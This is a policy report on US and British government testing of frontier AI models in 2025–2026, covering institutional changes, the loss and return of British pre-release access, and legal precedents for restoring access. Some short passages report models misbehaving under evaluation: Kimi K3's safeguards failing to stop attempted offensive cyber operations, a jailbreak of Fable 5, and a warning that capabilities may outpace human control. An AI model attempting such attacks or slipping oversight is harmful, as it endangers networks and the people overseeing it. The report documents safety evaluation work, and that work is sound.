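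### Two directors in four months

CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its agreements. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then dropped him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns after four days, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. But the department said it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

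The agreements survived this, and Chris Fall, the replacement, announced the three new ones less than two weeks later. On 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was resigning too, three months into the job, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting head, and there was still no permanent head late in the year.

Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Nothing suggests the agreements ended, but the removal made them harder for outsiders to follow, and a later official could let one lapse without the public noticing.

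### The end of most public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see.

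The objections came from both parties. In *CAISI Letter*, addressed to two White House officials, Republican senator Budd (2026) argued that open findings help researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models through its published work. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role and asked only that CAISI keep its own mission and publish where possible.

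Despite the pause, in July CAISI and the British institute published a joint preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan required it to research both (Khanna 2026, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*).

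The agreements let the government test models, so the pause did not breach them. But it reduced outside access, because developers and officials still learned what CAISI found while academics, foreign governments and customers mostly did not. Publishing results also protects a testing programme slightly, because people notice when the reports stop.

### The June order and the secret framework

The new order, Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary early access, moved the main work away from CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide which models the framework would cover, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Budd's letter notes that the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments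 with developers and researchers.

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, kept a smaller role. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared the signed order with a rejected draft from May and found that the final text added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. The length of the review mattered to the companies, and BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed to cut it from the draft's 90 days to 14.

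The order kept testing voluntary but changed its purpose again, this time to cybersecurity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" and the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. The second point overlooks the three agreements for such testing that CAISI had announced four weeks earlier.

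On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials briefed a group of invited companies and told them that the text would stay private. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Some in the industry worried that companies that missed the briefing would not opt in because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to.

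Secrecy also makes the framework easier to end. Trump had to revoke a published order to remove Biden's reporting duty, and the revocation was public the same day. A later administration could abandon the August framework without public notice by no longer responding to companies.

Government reviews had begun before the framework existed. Forlini reports that after officials used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, they worked with the company on the models' security before letting them back on the market. Officials worked closely with OpenAI ahead of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google said later that month that it had given the government a cyber model before release. Access that summer therefore did not depend on the framework. It may have depended more on the export controls, since a company that has just seen officials take a rival's models off the market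 has a good reason to volunteer its own for review.

### Britain: a research body that Labour meant to strengthen

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating faster than they had expected. He wanted a government tester because he thought companies should not "mark their own homework". But the institute had no legal power to make companies hand anything over. The AI Security Institute says that by spring 2024 it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had baseline results for models already on the market.

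Labour came to power that July, having pledged in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The new government's first King's Speech, the yearly statement of the laws a government plans to pass, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

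That bill never appeared. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention powers for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill either. Ministers let the plan for compulsory testing lapse without announcing that they had dropped it, much as developers have done with some of their own promises.

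Labour renamed the institute from Safety to Security, much as the American institute was renamed four months later, but the British institute's purpose changed less. Kyle wrote to both Houses of Parliament, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute kept publishing its research.

The British institute also kept its access. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it publicly, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get it for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The British figure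 covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than the totals make it look, but still large.

### Burnham and the abolition of DSIT

Burnham took office in the week of 20 July 2026 promising major reform. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, expected his main difficulty to be balancing domestic priorities against a harsher international setting. Burnham's reforms included abolishing DSIT, the department that housed the institute. A British prime minister can reorganise departments without an act of Parliament, and Sunak had created DSIT in much the same way in 2023.

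The institute continued after its department, DSIT, was abolished, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work from the centre, began making announcements for it. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would become vice-chair and also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. The autumn Budget added £120 million for the institute to develop standards, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

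The testing also continued. In September the Cabinet Office said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Later that month Britain lost early access to American models for 17 days, after a White House request unrelated to the change of prime minister.

The new government clearly wanted the institute's advice. On 29 November the institute's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Their main judgement, which they called highly uncertain, was that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement "has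 come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times quotes these passages in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had the institute publish it. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of the agreement's four proposed principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. He took a softer approach with the companies. He "asked" them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

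The letter probably makes the institute safer under Burnham, who could hardly close the source of his own warning without explaining why. It does not strengthen the institute's legal position. A prime minister who wanted to hear less about AI risk might treat such letters as a reason to replace the directors.

### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

Eleven days before the letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had pointed to the same weakness, that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The MPs want an AI safety bill in the next session of Parliament. They would leave the institute as a source of technical advice and give the legal powers to a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House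 of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that developers must allow independent testing. Soon afterwards, in early December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was asked whether the law should force them to. He said that this would risk Britain losing access to models that companies build in the United States and China. He thought regulation with "no one to regulate" was as bad as having the companies and no regulation, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

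Reynolds has a point about leverage, since a British law would struggle to reach a model that a California company keeps to itself, and early warning is most valuable for such models. But Britain had no such law in September 2026 and lost access anyway. Keeping testing voluntary may avoid provoking companies, but it doesn't stop Washington from interrupting access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should build up work that depends on it less, such as support for British auditing firms.

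### Whether the function or the form protected testing

Testing may have lasted because it was useful to each new government, whatever the legal basis for it, or because the form of the arrangement made it hard to end. The table shows the basis for each part of the arrangement and what happened to it.

| Part of the arrangement | What it rested on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports from US developers | Biden's executive order | Trump ended them on his first day |
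| US testing agreements of 2024 | Consent of the agency and the companies | CAISI renegotiated both and added three |
| The US institute | Executive decisions | It got a new name and purpose, and lost two directors in 2026 |
| CAISI's public reports | Officials' discretion | Officials paused most of them in June 2026 |
| The British institute | A ministerial decision | Labour kept it and gave it more money |
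| Labour's plan for binding rules | A manifesto pledge | No bill had appeared by December 2026 |
| DSIT | A prime minister's decision | Burnham abolished it |

No statute protected any of these agreements, and a new government could have ended every one of them within weeks. When ministers or presidents did want to end something, they did so quickly. This is strong evidence that the form of the agreements did not protect the testing, at least not by making it legally difficult to end.

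The form of the 2024 agreements may have helped them last, though in a weaker sense. Because they were separate from Biden's order, Trump could revoke the order without deciding anything about them. They also imposed nothing on companies that hadn't agreed to them, so nobody had much reason to lobby for their removal. There was much more reason to lobby against the reporting duty. The selection problem applies here too, since the less demanding arrangement was the one that lasted.

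Function better explains why testing continued, because each government gave it a purpose that suited its own aims. Sunak wanted a check on companies' claims, Trump's officials wanted to know about national security risks and Chinese competitors, and Burnham wants evidence for an international agreement. The Trump administration cut back publication the most, and publication mainly served people outside government.

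However, it is easy to find a use for something after it has survived, so the function explanation needs to be tested on a case that could have contradicted it. The best case is early 2025, when Trump's officials arrived hostile to Biden's AI policy and could have closed the institute. They kept it and redirected it toward their own priorities, as the explanation predicts. The explanation fits the propaganda studies less well, because CAISI reportedly stopped publishing on a subject that Trump's own plan had assigned to it. Rivalry between agencies seems a likelier cause than a change in what the government wanted.

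Developers also benefit from the agreements, through free testing by people with classified knowledge about weapons and a good relationship with a government that can block their exports. Their willingness to sign with both administrations would help explain why the American agreements lasted, and it has little to do with the legal form or the government's purposes.

Three changes of government is also a very small sample. By the same arithmetic as for a developer's kept promises, an unbroken run of three can't rule out a 63% chance of closure at each change. The evidence is weaker still because Burnham and Starmer belong to the same party and the American and British institutes help each other.

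Legal form should matter most when a government wants the testing to stop altogether, and no government has yet wanted that. Some members of Congress want to establish CAISI in statute. If they succeed and a later president has no use for the tests, the functional account predicts that CAISI would keep its name and budget but receive few models. The argument from form implies that officials would have to continue testing or ask Congress to release them from that duty.

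## How Britain lost and regained early access to American models in 2026

In September 2026 the British government wanted its AI Security Institute to keep testing American models before release, and the leading developers had agreed. The White House then asked two of them to make the British wait, although neither the British nor the developers had asked to end the arrangement. The episode shows how a third party with power over a company can interfere with the company's promises, but much of the account comes from anonymous officials.

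### From Mythos Preview to the June directive

In April the institute tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the public because of its hacking abilities, on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

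The institute also worked on Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that the institute had spent part of the weeks before the launch attacking Fable's safeguards, alongside the US government and private testers.

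On 12 June 2026, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. At 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, the company had received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It switched both models off for all customers to ensure compliance. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It thought the jailbreak it had reviewed was narrow and revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find. It complied anyway, and said that a power to block models should rest on a transparent statutory process.

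The directive's literal wording would have shut out the institute's British staff but not the American who leads its red team. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

Later in June the Trump administration took a softer approach to OpenAI. Citing one unnamed source, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that two White House offices, one of them the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The Information separately reported a memo in which Sam Altman told employees about the limited release and said it was "not our preferred long term model". The two reports are consistent, so the request very probably happened. It concerned OpenAI's customers, and Axios reported nothing about British testers, but it showed that the White House could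 get a company to hold back a model without issuing an order.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language digest of the newspaper's reporting.

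On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad. The Financial Times then reported that the British institute had not tested the model, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked for this, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic did not explain its decision.

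The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This careful wording does not mean that the institute could test every important model.

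An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request again came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The next day a British official confirmed the report in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and Anthropic to Politico, and the White House didn't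 reply to either outlet.

Unnamed officials of both governments therefore agree that the White House made the request, which is fairly strong evidence that it did. The date of the request is less certain. LBC later reported that it led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released that model on 1 September, so if LBC is right, the White House must have asked before then, more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. The wording of Anthropic's announcement makes this plausible. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a Telegraph story, puts the request in late September and Anthropic's decision after it, which cannot be right because the model was already out.

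In defending the request, the official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is also hard to reconcile with the record, because the institute had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release. The claim can be true only if American testers finished first both times, but Anthropic described the American and British work on Fable as taking place over the same weeks. Bloomberg's description of the request as a change of policy seems more accurate.

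It is also unclear how much the institute missed. Anthropic appears to have complied, but the reports do not name any OpenAI model that the institute should have received during those weeks but did not.

### Seventeen days

Two days before Politico's story, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met Trump in New York during the United Nations General Assembly. Burnham was there to promote a leading role for the institute and a single set of global principles for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

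British ministers kept negotiating. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a speech the next day, Narayan said the institute was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He described weeks of work with the American government and the developers, from a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the meetings in New York, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

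Narayan said the talks were meant to "retain" access, without acknowledging any loss. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Asked about the future, Narayan said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models, but that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

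Narayan's speech confirmed that testing was under way, but the claim that the White House had cleared all three companies rests on the Telegraph's report. The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as receiving the request. Narayan did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or what Washington had been promised in return.

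Cavanaugh and Camilleri gave the usual figure for the interruption when they wrote that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, the gap had already lasted 40 days when the Telegraph's story appeared.

Policy experts disagreed about what the episode meant for Britain. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come", and thought any British AI strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute for more than two years was unserious. Others noted that the AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so one missing model might be an exception. Politico's report two weeks later supported McBride's view, but the October reversal weakened it. Both events fit a more modest conclusion, that Britain has early access when the White House doesn't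 object.

### How a third party can interrupt a promise

The developer had offered access and the British government wanted it, but the developer was subject to the law of another country, whose government wanted access first. This doesn't quite match any of the three usual threats to access (a new government, a change in the developer's interests and a lack of enforcement).

The June directive probably made the September request more effective, because it had shown that Washington could take a company's best models off the market in an afternoon. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written after the June directive for a British defence think tank, warned that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". It noted that the US government had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Such a company has little leverage to refuse a request,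 and all the developers want government contracts.

This pressure can be strong even if another export ban is unlikely, because a ban would be so expensive. Take again the developer that earns $50 million of goodwill from a promise costing $30 million to keep, and suppose, with invented figures, that a ban would cost it $2 billion in sales and that defying a White House request makes one two percentage points more likely. Defiance then has an expected cost of $40 million, which raises the cost of keeping the promise to $70 million. A developer that foresaw this would not have made the promise, and one that had already made it would have a good reason to break it.

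The US government can also shorten British access without refusing it. Under Trump's order of 2 June, it may have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If a developer gave it the full 30 days, British testers would have at most five days with a model released on day 35, and none with one released on day 30. The developer could keep its word to both governments only by delaying the launch, which most developers dislike more than a short British test.

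### The US-UK memorandum and the network of institutes

Britain and the United States already had an agreement on AI testing. On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between their departments. They announced that their countries' AI safety institutes would develop a common approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, share information and explore staff exchanges.

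These are plans, and a memorandum of understanding does not normally create legal obligations. Under the announced terms, neither government promised to give the other a model or to let developers do so. The only test the announcement specified was on a publicly available model. In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested models before release, but only because the companies consented.

The memorandum also did little to protect British access in 2026. It covered cooperation between two technical bodies, whereas the September request came from a White House office that had not signed it. The June directive came from the Commerce Department, which had signed the memorandum.

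Britain also belongs to a wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and its members include the American institute and bodies in Europe, Asia and Africa. The British institute uses the network to share good testing practice with its counterparts, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Britain's separate memorandum with Australia adds possible staff exchanges. These links spread testing methods, which remain useful when access stops, but they don't give members access to models. Most members have no leading developer at home, so if Washington closes off the newest American models, they are all shut out at the same time.

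Burnham has since offered the institute's capabilities to other countries. If they accept, a future loss of access would affect them as well as Britain. This might make Washington more reluctant to cut off access, or more inclined to see the institute as a foreign attempt to govern American technology.

### What a British statute could have changed

A British statute could have required developers to give the institute 14 days with a frontier model before releasing it in Britain. That would have put some pressure on the developers of widely sold models, because a delay in testing would have delayed British sales. A company could have told the White House that complying with its request would mean losing the British market.

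But the law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to American organisations. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want statutory powers of access, but acknowledge that most leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction.

Parliament could instead require access to every frontier model, wherever the developer releases it. Britain could enforce this most easily against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and least easily against a company with only a sales office in Britain. If the US government then issued an export order blocking that access, the company could not obey both governments. It would almost certainly obey Washington, as Anthropic did in June while publicly disagreeing with the directive.

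In September, by contrast, the White House only made a request. A company with a legal duty to Britain could have replied that it was not free to agree. Officials would then have had to drop the matter or issue a formal order with a date and stated legal grounds, which the company could have challenged in court. This is probably the most that a statute could have achieved, but it matters because informal pressure is easy for a government to use and hard for anyone else to see. A statute might also keep some developers out of Britain, as the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has warned.

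A much smaller law could also help by requiring any developer that has promised the institute access to report within a few days that it has withheld a model and whether a government asked it to. That would not have restored access to Mythos 5.1, but Parliament would have known by early September what it instead learned from a newspaper on the 24th. The White House could try to forbid such reports, though that would itself be a formal step.

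The present government has not proposed any of this. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised that "we will legislate wherever necessary". The changes he announced to a cyber security bill concern the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He opened the speech with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Britain now has the opposite problem with frontier models, because it has expert testers but no law to back them.

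Some developers say they would accept a law. At a parliamentary hearing on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Anthropic's head for Europe said that safety rules should be mandatory, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). OpenAI's representative wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting, while the representatives of Google DeepMind and Meta declined to back a compulsory framework. These statements do not commit any company to supporting compulsory access for the institute, and a company that favours British law in principle may still want to avoid conflicting demands from London and Washington.

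The European Union offers a rough comparison. Its AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office powers to evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them, as RUSI pointed out. Yet in September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just begun testing Mythos 5, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1. This suggests that a strong law on other AI matters did not give Europe quick access. It doesn't show that the Act failed, because ENISA is a different body from the AI Office and Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Europe.

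### What a treaty could have changed

Unlike a British statute, a treaty could bind the United States, whose government caused the interruption. It might forbid either government to stop a developer from giving models to the other's institute, or require written notice and reasons for doing so. Under such a treaty, the June directive and the September request would have been breaches, or at least official acts that Britain could contest.

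But a court ruling on the treaty would have come far too late to give the institute access to the model, whereas Narayan's lobbying apparently worked within weeks. Both American interventions in 2026 were also made on security grounds, so a security exception that let Washington decide when it applied would have covered them.

Britain would also need an American signature. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office has not said that the compact would be legally binding. The compact's proposed principle on independent checks would not settle whether British experts may see an American model before release.

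A narrower agreement between the two governments seems more achievable. In September the White House said it wanted American agencies to test first, which leaves room for the British to test second. A treaty could accept that order and set fixed periods before release, for example 20 days for American agencies and then 14 for the British institute. Washington would also gain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the handling of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, whose annual budget is about one-eighth as large. Companies would probably resist such a treaty more than either government would, because they would have to finish each model 34 days before launch.

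## Access rights withdrawn and restored in domestic law

When Britain lost early access to American models, it could only lobby, because no law gave the AI Security Institute a right to that access. People who lose access under domestic law sometimes have other ways to regain it. In several American and European cases involving phones, animal records, social media data, detention centres and press passes, officials or companies withdrew access, and a legislature, a court or a new government later restored some or all of it. A related request, for legal protection for AI safety research, failed in 2024.

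### Phone unlocking and AI research under one copyright rule

Section 1201 of American copyright law forbids breaking a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and an exemption lapses if the Librarian doesn't renew it.

From 2006, one exemption let people unlock their mobile phones by changing the software that tied them to one network. On 28 October 2012, the Librarian narrowed it to phones bought before late January 2013, mainly because carriers and shops by then offered plenty of unlocked phones. More than 114,000 people petitioned the White House to reverse this, according to Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Officials first worked with the carriers on a voluntary agreement, according to the White House's *Statement from the President on Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless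 Competition Act* (2014). Congress then unanimously passed a bill to restore the exemption, and President Obama signed it on 1 August 2014, about 18 months after buyers of new phones lost the exemption.

The U.S. *Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act* (2014) replaced the 2012 wording of the exemption with the 2010 wording and let owners ask someone else to do the unlocking. But Congress expressly left the Librarian's power over exemptions unchanged, so the Librarian could have dropped the exemption again at the next review in 2015. The Librarian has renewed it at every review since, and Congress's unanimous vote probably helped.

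At the 2024 review, AI researchers sought an exemption that would let them get around the protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful behaviour. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but they feared it would not cover work on bias. In October 2024 the Librarian refused the request, following the Copyright Office's advice. The Office reasoned that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, because these came mostly from the companies' control of their own online platforms, through measures such as suspending accounts, rather than from copyright law.

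This reasoning seems sound for models that run on a company's servers. An exemption protects a researcher from a claim under section 1201, but it doesn't oblige the company to give the researcher access. The unlocking law similarly covers connecting a phone to a network only when the network's operator allows it. Phone owners could accept that limit because rival operators wanted their business, but a researcher banned by OpenAI can't study OpenAI's model through a rival company.

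The refusal will still deter some researchers, because those who get past a technical barrier may have to argue in court about whether it counts as a digital lock. An exemption would have removed that worry, but it would not have given anyone working access to a model.

### Public records that officials took offline

The US Department of Agriculture inspects laboratories, zoos and breeders under the Animal Welfare Act, and for years it published the inspection reports online. On 3 February 2017, two weeks into Trump's first term, it took the database down, citing privacy and litigation. It restored some records within weeks, but people who wanted the others had to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which can take months.

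Animal welfare groups sued, and in August 2019 a federal appeals court in California ruled that they had standing and that a court could order an agency to post records online. Before the case finished, Congress added a clause to the spending law that Trump signed on 20 December 2019, giving the department 60 days to restore the records in full, with only signatures blacked out. The department complied in February 2020, three years after the removal.

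Trump therefore signed the law that undid his own administration's decision. To stop it, he would have had to veto funding for much of the government. A standalone AI testing bill would probably face a veto, but Congress could add a short clause to a spending bill requiring CAISI to publish the results that officials told it to withhold in June 2026. Giving testers access to unreleased models this way would be harder, because CAISI does not own them.

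White House visitor logs had no such protection. Obama began publishing them in 2009 after lawsuits by a watchdog group. The Trump White House announced in April 2017 that it would stop, citing security and privacy. Outsiders could do little about it, because FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had ruled in 2013 that records of visits to the president's office fell outside the law. Access returned through an election, when Biden took office and resumed publication in May 2021.

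### The duty to explain a reversal

An agency that drops a policy usually has to give adequate reasons. The leading recent case is *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began protecting from deportation certain people who had arrived in the country as children. The first Trump administration ended the programme in 2017, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside by five votes to four because the department had not given adequate reasons for it.

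All sides agreed that the department could end the programme, but it lost because of how it made the decision. It had not considered ending benefits such as eligibility for work permits while keeping the protection from deportation. It had also failed to weigh how far people had arranged their lives around the programme (their "reliance interests").

If the Commerce Department ended CAISI's testing in a one-line email, an evaluator that had hired staff to take part might argue that the department had ignored its reliance on the program. But the evaluator would first have to show that the email was a final decision that courts may review, and that ending the agreements harmed it directly. Even if the evaluator won, the department could end the testing again with a fuller explanation.

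The duty also has a large gap, because it comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which binds agencies but not the president. A presidential order ended Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers, so nobody could have used the *Regents* rule to challenge the revocation itself. Journalists excluded by the White House have to rely on the Constitution instead.

### Researchers' access to social media data

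Companies can withdraw access without giving reasons that would satisfy a court. Twitter used to let academics collect large numbers of public posts for free. In February 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it announced the end of free access, which Musk said scammers were abusing. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists see which posts were spreading on Facebook, in August 2024. Meta said the tool gave an incomplete picture, and it offered a replacement with stricter rules on who could use it.

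The European Union had meanwhile made access a legal duty. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data without undue delay. This duty applied to Twitter, by then called X, from late August 2023, six months after the announcement. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data, though that route opened only in October 2025.

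Access that worked in practice took much longer. In December 2025, more than two years after the duty to provide access began, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier, it had reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also made access too burdensome.

Article 40 is still the closest of these precedents to a statute on access to AI models, because it binds private companies, including American ones that want European users. It also has regulators do the vetting for access to internal data, whereas each AI company picks its own auditor under the 2026 White House accord.

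### Surprise visits to immigration detention sites

Every year since 2019, Congress has attached a clause, known as a rider, to a spending law to protect its members' visits to immigration detention sites, according to JURIST's *Federal judge again blocks limits on lawmakers' ICE detention facility visits* (2026). Under the text quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026), no money in the act "may be used to prevent" members of Congress from entering these sites for oversight. DHS may ask congressional staff for 24 hours' notice, but the clause does not allow it to require notice from members.

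In June 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that runs the sites, began demanding seven days' notice anyway. It also decided that its field offices did not count as detention sites. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted that ICE later removed the guidance from its website without explanation. Twelve House Democrats, led by Joe Neguse, sued on 30 July. On 17 December Judge Jia Cobb suspended the policies under the APA.

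Twenty-two days later, on 8 January 2026, Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, reissued the notice rule and told ICE to enforce it only with money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, to which the rider did not apply. According to The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026), she ratified the rule on 2 February. By then, a brief lapse in funding had caused the rider to lapse too. Cobb issued a temporary order against the January rule the same day and suspended both versions on 2 March.

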